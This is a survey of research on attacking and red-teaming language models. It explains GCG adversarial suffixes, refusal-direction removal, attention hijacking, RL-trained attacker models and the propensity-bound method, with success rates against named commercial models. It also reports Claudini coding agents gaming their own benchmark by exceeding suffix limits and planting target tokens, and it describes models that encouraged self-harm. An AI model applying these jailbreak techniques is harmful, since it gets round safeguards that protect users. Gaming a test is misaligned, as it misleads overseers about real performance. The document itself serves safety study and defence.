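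In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives a broader explanation that does not depend on counting liberties. He says the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for loops. One rule concerns eyes, the empty points that a group encloses. A group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by checking who controls the four corner points around it. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a loop survives with two eyes that look false by this test. Human players also get this wrong at first, but they usually learn the exception quickly once someone explains it.

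### Newer networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It recognised circular patterns more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.07 instead of 2.58, and reduced an adversarial program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used 24 games from Wang and colleagues' original attacker. By May 2023, KataGo could also resist that attacker, but it still lost to new ones.

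KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. It gives no results for circular groups. Stronger ordinary play is poor evidence of how well KataGo handles them, because KataGo was already far stronger than the first attackers that beat it.

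Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of loops. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The outcome of a fight between groups can depend on how many liberties each has, which ones they share, how large their eyes are and whether a third group is involved. Each combination can also occur with a loop, so there are too many cases to add by hand. Wu expects the network to still get some of them wrong.

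## Meaningless text that makes a chat model drop its refusal

An attacker who writes text has to choose among separate moves, as a Go player does. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a program that makes these choices automatically. It finds an adversarial suffix, a short string of mostly meaningless text that makes a chat model comply instead of refusing when added to the end of a harmful request.

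### Why text is harder to search

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 100 to 101, but can't change a token by a similarly small amount. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the rest of the computation is smooth enough for gradients. But the vocabulary contains only a fixed set of embeddings, so changing the embedding of "cat" slightly produces a list of numbers that belongs to no token, and nobody can type it into a chat window.

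Zou and colleagues found it easy to build attacks from these in-between embeddings, but converting them back to real tokens is hard. PEZ, an earlier method that repeatedly rounds its embeddings to real tokens, failed to make the open chat model Vicuna-7B produce any of the 100 strings they tested. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes.

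Text is easier to attack than images in one respect, because the change doesn't have to be small. Gibberish can't make a harmful request acceptable, so the attacker can add any text.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search

The search needs a loss to reduce. Zou and colleagues chose one that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to comply. They didn't target a particular harmful answer because there are many ways to comply, and a suffix built for one answer would fit only one request. They included the restatement because a suffix that made only the word "Sure" likely might do so by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

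If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and t₁, …, t_H are the tokens of the agreeing phrase, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(t_i \mid x,\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}\big)$$

The method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary 20-token suffix and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary.
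2. Shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting suffix to get its true loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss.

If the gradient's entries for tokens a and b at some position are g_a and g_b, it estimates that replacing a with b will change the loss by about g_b − g_a. This would be accurate for a tiny change, but replacing a token is a large one, so the program uses the estimate only to decide which swaps to test. Testing every possible single swap in a 20-token suffix would take about 640,000 tests, while a full run of 500 steps tests only 256,000 suffixes.

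An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. With the same number of tests per step, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B produce 25 of 100 chosen strings exactly, while GCG made it produce 88. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt succeeded with 3 strings and GCG with 57.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, the program adds up the losses for several of them. It starts with one request and includes the next once the suffix works on all the earlier ones. It can also add up losses over several models.

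### Results in 2023

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and, in a separate run, on 84% with Llama-2.

The researchers then used open models to build suffixes and tried them on commercial models whose weights they could not see. The table gives success rates over 388 requests. In the last column, an attack on a request counts as successful if any of four suffixes worked.

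| Target model | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The PaLM-2 figures are somewhat inflated, because an attack counted as successful if any of eight sampled replies complied. The GPT-3.5 figures are probably higher partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Attacks on images also transfer better to a model from models trained to imitate it. Longer searches did not always improve transfer. After about the middle of the run, the suffixes transferred less well, even though the loss on the open models kept falling.

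Some of the suffixes were partly readable. One contained a recognisable instruction to restate the first sentence with an agreeing word, although the search started from arbitrary text and had no built-in rules of grammar.

### A direction for refusal

The search itself gives no account of why the suffixes work. The first useful clue came from a study of how models refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activity of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each set and subtracted:

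$$r = \text{mean activity (harmful)} - \text{mean activity (harmless)}$$

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on other instructions. To remove it, they subtracted from every activity vector x its component along r̂, which is r scaled to length 1:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

If the activity were (3, 4) and the refusal direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

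The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but removing the direction made them comply with many of these. Adding it to the models' activity made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them so that no layer writes along r̂. Arditi and colleagues did this to a model with 70 billion weights for less than $5, and its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed. But the edit did not always stop a model from refusing. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one.

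They then ran 128 harmful requests on a small model, Qwen 1.8B, with no suffix, with an adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The refusal direction was strongly active when the requests had no suffix or a random one. With the adversarial suffix, its activity fell to about the level for harmless requests. They acknowledge that they tested only one adversarial suffix on one model.

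Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, changed GCG's objective to search for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction, without using a target phrase. Suppressing the direction across all layers and positions worked better than suppressing it at one place. Smaller models remained vulnerable, but larger ones resisted both these attacks and ordinary suffixes, given the limited computation available.

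Refusal involves more than one direction in a model's activity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model can't do. But pushing the activity along any of these directions has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. It also reports that Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still encodes the request as harmful.

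That separation may resolve an apparent conflict. Arditi and colleagues found that their suffix strongly suppressed refusal, but they mention an earlier study in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the two studies measured different things.

### How the suffix reaches the reply

In each layer of a language model, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head assigns weights that determine how much every earlier token contributes. Arditi and colleagues looked at the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request, but when the suffix was present, their weight shifted to the suffix.

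Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this shift on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model, each optimised for one request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest on 20% to 60%. They call this share the suffix's universality.

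They first looked at how the suffix affects the reply. For 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens, the fixed markers that software inserts between the user's message and the reply. Blocking attention to the words of the reply itself only occasionally made an attack fail.

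The suffix does more than make the model open its reply with an agreeing phrase. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that phrase into the reply themselves, blocking the route still made over 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

They also ran the reverse test on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. In most pairs, the failed attack then worked, even though its input still contained the ineffective suffix.

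To measure how much each part of the input contributes, they used a dominance score. Let Yᵢ be what token i contributes to the attention output at the last template token, and Y the total. For a group of tokens T, the score is

$$D_T = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i\in T} Y_i,\; Y \big\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. If the request contributes (1, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the total is (4, 1). The suffix then scores 13/17, or about 0.76, and the request scores 4/17, or about 0.24.

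GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other added text, which included random words, formatting instructions and jailbreaks written by hand. In the later layers, the request's contribution almost vanished. This is the "hijacking" in the title, and it offers a direct reason for the weak refusal direction, because the model forms its reply from positions that now contain little information about the harmful request.

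Hijacking was stronger in suffixes that worked on more requests. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 350 suffixes at layer 20 of Gemma2, and 0.62 across 100 suffixes at layer 21 of Qwen2.5. These correlations are moderate, so other factors matter too. But the pattern remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues used only attacks that ended in a refusal, so the hijacking score isn't just a by-product of success.

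The finding also led to a stronger attack. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5.

One defence finds the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. It needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to know where a suffix begins. Attack success fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama-3.1. Scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

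The researchers assembled each test set so that 60% of its prompts were attacks that had already worked, which means the 60% does not show how often such attacks normally succeed. They had made the suffixes for the undefended models, so the test did not include adaptive attacks.

The position of the text also matters. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes GCG attacks that put the optimised tokens before the request. These attacks succeed even though attention in most layers stays mainly on the request. Hijacking of the later layers is therefore a better explanation for suffix attacks than for attacks with optimised text in general.

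### Coding agents that improve the search

By 2026 researchers had published more than 30 methods that build on GCG or compete with it. *Claudini* (2026) tests whether a coding agent can invent better ones. The agent, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, writes the algorithm that searches for suffixes, not the suffixes themselves. It starts with the code and results of 33 earlier methods, proposes a new variant, programs it, runs it with a fixed amount of computation, studies the result and tries again.

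One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query. The researchers then ran each algorithm on 40 new queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted how often the classifier labeled them safe. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of the queries. Two independent runs of the agent produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%.

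The other experiment used no harmful requests. The algorithm had to find 15 tokens that made a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the task measures only how well the algorithm searches. The agent ran 100 experiments on three models. For comparison, the researchers tuned each of the 25 best earlier methods for 100 trials with Optuna, a standard program for choosing settings automatically.

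The table shows the average loss (lower is better) on targets the agent had never seen. Versions 53 and 82 of the agent's algorithm tied for the best overall average.

| Model | Used in development | Best earlier method | Version 53 | Version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 3.05 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 2.44 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
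| Llama-3-8B | No | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The agent's lead is large on Qwen and Llama-3, but older methods do better on Llama-2 and on Gemma-2, one of the two models held out from development. This comparison is strict because it picks the best earlier method separately for each model. Across all five models, the best single earlier method averaged 2.51, and the agent's two best methods averaged 1.85.

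The algorithms also worked in a real attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. Using the agent's best algorithm, the researchers built suffixes that made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. The agent had not developed the algorithm on this model or task. The algorithm transferred, but it still needed this model's gradients to build each new suffix.

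Most of the progress came from combining existing methods. Version 82 builds on ADC, an earlier method that starts with a blend of tokens at each position and gradually forces it towards a single token. It adds another method's trick of rescaling gradients in some layers, and it changes how ADC adds up its losses. It comes from a family with 46 variants that differ only in their settings. The new ideas were mostly ways to escape when the search gets stuck, such as replacing random tokens after a long time without improvement.

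The agent also depended heavily on earlier methods. Its best training loss was 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, compared with 0.12 when it started with all 33 methods. Even in the GCG-only run, it found another published method on the internet. *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm and attributes this partly to the set-up, in which the agent could test an idea only by running a whole attack. That explanation is plausible but untested. The lack of a new algorithm may not matter much to a defender, since recombining existing methods was enough to beat every tuned earlier method on average.

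The agents also exploited their own test. Late in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points and reused its previous best suffix. The training loss fell, but performance on new queries did not improve. Within eight attempts, an agent running GPT-5.5 found that it could place the target tokens in the starting input. The researchers told it to stop and left that version out of the main comparison.

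### Odd text, open weights and uneven transfer

A defender can often spot a GCG suffix because it doesn't look like something a person would write. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and a filter can block any text above a threshold. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that such a filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text. The filter did badly against readable attacks, and it can cause false refusals because code, links and mathematics also have high perplexity. GCG suffixes are also fragile, and a defence that makes random edits to the prompt reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming.

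Attackers can respond to perplexity filters, which block text that a language model finds improbable, by searching for readable text. *AutoDAN* (2023) describes a gradient method whose suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. A perplexity filter would have to block over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%. Suffixes from *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) also passed perplexity filters, but they had no such advantage against a filter that judges the meaning of the reply. Attackers can also have another language model write the attacks, so that the text is fluent from the start.

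A more serious limit is that finding a suffix requires the model's weights, which *Claudini* cites as a reason to expect little misuse. Someone who runs an open model can remove its refusals more easily by editing the weights, as Arditi and colleagues did. Suffixes are more useful to an attacker who can study a model's weights but controls only part of its input, as in a prompt injection against a company that uses an open model.

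Against a closed model, an attacker has to rely on transfer, which is much less reliable than the 2023 results suggested. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the success against GPT-3.5, but GCG suffixes did not transfer reliably to open models trained on human preferences, such as Llama-2 and Gemma, or even between two sizes of Llama-2. Two of three suffixes optimised on Llama-2 models produced no harmful replies from those same models.

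The choice of judge also affects the reported success rates. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a useless reply can count as harmful. HarmBench uses a trained classifier instead. In its tests, GCG succeeded 34.5% of the time against Llama-2 7B when it optimised a suffix for each request, while Zou and colleagues reported 56% on a different set of requests.

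*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more recent results. It tested prompt injections on 20 pairs of tasks, using suffixes built on the small open model Qwen3-4B. Against Qwen3-235B, a far larger model from the same family, the attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time with suffixes built for one task and 29.6% with suffixes built for many. They succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 7.7% with the suffixes built for many tasks. Models released since then may do better or worse.

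Similar representations help explain the difference between families. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares all 380 ordered pairs among 20 open models. Jailbreaks transferred better between models that represent ordinary prompts in similar ways, and no very similar pair had weak transfer. An attacker would therefore do best to build suffixes on an open model that resembles the target, as Vicuna resembled GPT-3.5.

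A low transfer rate also gives little information about how well a model would withstand a direct search like the one that broke Meta-SecAlign-70B. The developer of a closed model can run such a search privately and get a much better estimate of the worst case than suffixes built on someone else's model would provide.

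## Language models that question other language models

A tester can have a second language model write the test inputs instead of using gradients to search for a meaningless suffix. Its questions are fluent, it doesn't need the target's weights, and the tester can direct it by describing in plain English what to look for.

### Half a million questions

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic method, in which one model writes questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the bad replies. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. The model that wrote the questions was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

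The attacker's first prompt was only the heading "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1. Gopher continued the list, and the researchers collected half a million different questions this way. The classifier marked 18,444 replies (3.7%) as offensive. Only 2.3% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid human testers had written for an earlier project. An ordinary user could therefore run into many of these failures by accident. For example, when asked which superpower it would like, the chatbot chose invisibility because this would let it spy on people.

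Some of the failures had obvious remedies. The chatbot kept repeating a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in its training text, so a developer could delete the joke before training the next version.

By changing the prompt and the checker, Perez and colleagues looked for other kinds of failure:

- **Copied text.** In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. In 821 of these cases the passage occurred there only once.
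- **Contact details.** The attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 replies contained one. The numbers included 479 from the training data, about 200 of them helplines. In one reply the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. A similar search for home addresses found only one, which was apparently made up.
- **Bias.** The attacker wrote 10,000 names of groups and 100,000 question templates to put them in. The chatbot was more often offensive about majority groups, such as white men, than about many minorities. Perez and colleagues blamed the wording of the chatbot's own prompt.
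- **Long conversations.** When the attacker kept up a hostile conversation, offensive replies became more common as it went on, because each one made the next more likely.

The method can miss failures because a language model asks some kinds of question much more often than others, and a classifier that can't detect a kind of harm will miss it in all half a million replies. The researchers recommended using the method alongside human testers, partly because the two found different failures. Of the 100 phrases that most often signalled an offensive reply, 37 did not appear in the human testers' data at all.

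### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

A success rate of 3.7% wastes most of the questions, so Perez and colleagues also trained the attacker with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the attacker writes a question and receives a score, called the reward, and the training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring questions more likely. If r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive, the reward was

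$$-\ln(1-r)$$

A reply that the classifier finds 50% likely to be offensive earns 0.69, and one it finds 99% likely earns 4.6.

The trained attacker got offensive replies to more than 40% of its questions, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most were variations of "If you were invisible, what would you do?", which had worked well.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that an attacker rewarded only for successful questions has no reason to look for a second kind once it has found one that works. Suppose questions about invisibility succeed 50% of the time and questions about embarrassing moments 40%. An attacker that asks both equally often succeeds 45% of the time, so training pushes it to ask only about invisibility.

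The usual brake is a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. If π is the trained attacker, π₀ is the original model and R is the reward, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best attacker by this measure asks each question x with a probability proportional to

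$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where R(x) is the average reward for that question. Take two questions that the original model asks equally often, one with an average reward of 1 and the other with 0.5. If β is 1, the trained attacker prefers the first by about 1.6 to 1. If β is 0.1, it prefers it by about 148 to 1. A small penalty therefore allows the collapse, while a large one keeps the attacker close to a model that wasn't much good at attacking. With a somewhat larger penalty, the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained was about as varied and as effective as the human testers.

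The collapse matters because developers use these attacks both to judge a model and to train the next one. A chatbot trained on thousands of questions about invisibility may learn little about anything else.

### Rewards for trying something new

Hong and colleagues added a reward for novelty. They compared each new test question with all the attacker's earlier ones, by shared word sequences and by meaning, and gave a larger reward the less it resembled them. A question that works still gets its basic reward when repeated, but its novelty reward shrinks each time, so the attacker eventually does better by trying something else. They also rewarded randomness in the attacker's choices. Randomness alone wasn't enough, because an attacker can choose at random among a few very different questions without ever finding new ones.

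In tests, the attacker provoked at least as many toxic replies as an attacker trained in the ordinary way, and its questions were much more varied. It also worked against a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 that its developers had trained heavily to avoid toxic replies.

OpenAI researchers had less success with the novelty reward when they used it as a baseline. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that its results varied greatly between training runs, and that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a person even when the diversity score was high.

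Their own approach separates choosing the goal of an attack from working out how to achieve it. First, a language model writes thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no test for success. For a prompt injection, the goal might be to make the model urge the user to exercise daily, and the test is whether the reply does that. These goals are easy to vary because none of them has to work as an attack. The attacker then receives one goal at a time, and its reward depends on whether a language model judges that the goal's test was passed.

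This still left attacks that pursued different goals in the same way, for example by always asking for a satirical article. So Beutel and colleagues had the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for differing from its earlier attempts. To compare only the style, they represented the meaning of each attack as a list of numbers and subtracted the part that lay along the directions of the goals.

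They multiplied the rewards for success and variety instead of adding them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety would beat one that scores 0.5 and 0.4 if the rewards were added (1.0 to 0.9), but it loses when they are multiplied (0.09 to 0.20).

The table shows their results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo by attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5. Higher diversity scores mean the attacks differ more from one another.

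| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained only to succeed | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

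The success rates in the table come from OpenAI's general moderation classifier, which flags any unsafe text. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the particular goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker with separate goals and 3% for the two that made several attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to get an unsafe reply of any kind, regardless of the goal they were given, so the table overstates how well separate goals worked for jailbreaks.

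Separate goals did better on prompt injections, where no general classifier exists and the success reward came entirely from each goal's own test. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and overall diversity hardly fell.

Moderation classifiers also narrow a search in another way. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker trained against one may learn only to provoke swearing, even if the classifier can recognise many other harms. Most such classifiers have also been trained on few examples of malware or stolen data. The team, at NVIDIA, trained an attacker with 8 billion weights on a range of stated goals, using a language model to write the marking scheme for each. They then tested it on goals that were not in its training, using separate detectors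 that were not used in training either. The trained attacker beat the untrained version on these goals too. This is better evidence than a high score from the training judge, because an attacker that had only learned to fool that judge would have no advantage with the new detectors.

### Choosing among known tactics

The attackers described so far have to discover their own tactics, although people have already published thousands. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics, which form about 670 million pairs of one request and one tactic. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random and told an attacker model to write an attack from each. Zymet and colleagues instead trained a small network to choose the combinations while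 the test was running.

The network has only 2,201 weights. In each round it receives 500 random combinations and estimates each one's chance of success, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. For each combination it then draws a random number from a bell curve with that centre and width, and it picks the combination with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. If one combination has a score of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a less familiar one has a score of 0.4 with an uncertainty of 0.2, the second will win about 31% of the time, so the network keeps trying unfamiliar combinations. After each attack the network is trained on the judge's verdict, and it is not allowed to reuse a combination that has already worked.

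Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 attacks on each of three open models, with one setting that favoured exploration and one that favoured success.

| Choice of combinations | Success on Mistral-7B | Success on Llama-3-70B | Success on Llama-3.3-70B | Different requests that worked on Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 864 |
| Adaptive, favouring exploration | 36.3% | 15.5% | 24.7% | 1,321 |
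| Adaptive, favouring success | 56.7% | 45.0% | 55.8% | 1,052 |

The last column shows a milder form of the collapse. With the setting that favoured success, the network's 4,500 successful attacks on Llama-3-70B used only 1,052 different requests, whereas the random method's 876 used 864. The exploring setting is better for finding out how many kinds of request get through, and the setting that favoured success is better for finding many attacks on the weakest points.

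The network also worked against models it had not been trained on. After training on Mistral-7B alone, it succeeded in 25.4% of attacks on Llama-3-70B with the setting that favoured success, nearly three times the random rate. On HarmBench, it succeeded on 93.4% of requests to Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method listed, although it could make up to 150 attempts at each request.

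The method can only use tactics already in its collection, and its targets were all older open models. The main results also depend on one classifier, Llama Guard 2, which may have labeled some harmful responses as safe and some safe ones as harmful. OpenAI's GPT-Red, covered in a later section, again uses attackers that learn for themselves, with far more computation.

### Prompts that make a rare reply more likely

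In these tests, the testers know roughly what a failure looks like, and the attacker deliberately tries to cause one. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, uses similar methods to find strange replies that models give to people who are not attacking them. Its investigator agents are language models that receive a description of a behaviour and write prompts that might elicit it.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, treat this as a problem of working backwards from a reply to its likely cause. By Bayes' rule, the probability that prompt x lies behind behaviour y is

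$$p(x\mid y)\;\propto\; p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

The first factor is large if the prompt makes the target show the behaviour, and the second is large if the prompt is natural text. A meaningless suffix might make the first factor large, but the second would be very small. Searching for the best prompts separately for each behaviour is slow, so the researchers trained investigator models to imitate this distribution and write suitable prompts directly.

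Training an investigator is difficult when the behaviour it searches for is very rare. If a prompt brings out the behaviour once in 100,000 replies, a sample of a few hundred replies will almost certainly not contain it. The investigator's reward is then zero, and it would also be zero for a prompt ten times better, so the reward gives no indication of how to improve. Schwettmann's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes how Transluce dealt with this by taking replies from a second model, which shows the behaviour readily, and using them to calculate a lower bound on how often the target model would show it.

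This works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, including those it never gives in the test. The tester can take a bad reply from the second model and calculate how likely the target was to produce exactly that text. Let p(y | x) be the target's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and q(y | x) the second model's. In the simplest case, every reply from the second model shows the behaviour, and then

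$$\log P(\text{behaviour}\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big]$$

The target's total probability of showing the behaviour is at least the average of p/q over replies drawn from the second model. This follows because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

Suppose ten different replies would show the behaviour, and the target gives each with a probability of one in a million. The true rate is one in 100,000. If the second model gives each of the ten a tenth of the time, p/q is always one in 100,000, and the bound equals the true rate. If it always gives the same one, the bound is one in a million, which is still correct but ten times too low. A low bound therefore doesn't show that a behaviour is rare, since the second model may have missed the target's most likely way of showing it.

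Transluce calls this the propensity bound, or PRBO. Replies usually show a behaviour to some degree, so the version used as a reward, which *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) also adopts, includes a judge's score S, multiplied by a constant λ:

$$\lambda S(x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)$$

The investigator now gets a higher reward for any prompt that makes the bad reply more likely, long before the target gives such a reply on its own. Once the investigator starts to write prompts that work, the target's own replies become useful too, so *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* also samples one of them and uses whichever reply gives the higher reward.

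The tester must be able to calculate the target's probabilities, which is straightforward for models with open weights. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page that carries Transluce's own summary, says the laboratory used the bound to test Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators found models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. In Schwettmann's example, a simulated user who is anxious and depressed asks for advice, and Qwen tells them to injure themselves as a reminder that they are alive.

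### A catalogue of strange replies

By July 2026 Transluce had collected enough of these cases to publish a catalogue. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six recent open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts that each begin with a single user message. The researchers used a white-box search, which gradually changes prompts to bring out a behaviour, and a black-box search, which writes and tests a great many prompts.

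Some of the behaviours are harmless, such as making up a name for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about sacrificing one passenger in a lifeboat. Others are dangerous. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B advised a seriously ill user to commit suicide to save their family money, and gave a crisis line number in the same reply. The model Inkling made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean kitchen tile grout. The researchers can't yet explain these replies.

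Judging the target's responses was a large part of the work. An automatic search finds the judge's mistakes as readily as the target's, because it is rewarded for both. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, so the search found such advice. Beutel and colleagues describe the same risk for their trained attackers and call it an open problem.

Chowdhury and colleagues gave the judge a detailed series of yes-or-no questions. People checked the transcripts the search found, and whenever they disagreed with the judge, a language model revised the questions. This continued until the people and the judge agreed consistently. The method is a good way to remove false alarms, but it probably does less about failures the judge overlooks, because people are less likely to see transcripts that the judge passes as normal.

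The choice of judge adds to this worry. Gemma 4 31B judged all the replies and was also one of the six models under test. If Gemma has learned to treat some bad advice as acceptable, it may both give that advice and approve it. Perez and colleagues similarly based the attacker, target and judge on Gopher. If all three share a blind spot, the target is prone to a failure that the attacker may not test for or the judge may pass. Using models from different developers should help, but many were trained on much the same text, so human checks are still necessary. Even a judge with a low error rate can distort the results when real failures are rare. A later section gives the calculation.

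### Auditors, and targets that notice them

WeirdChat's conversations last one turn, whereas an auditing agent can follow up on the target's replies and use tools to investigate. In 2025 Anthropic released an auditing agent called Petri, which the company says explores how different models behave overall and uncovers new kinds of misbehaviour.

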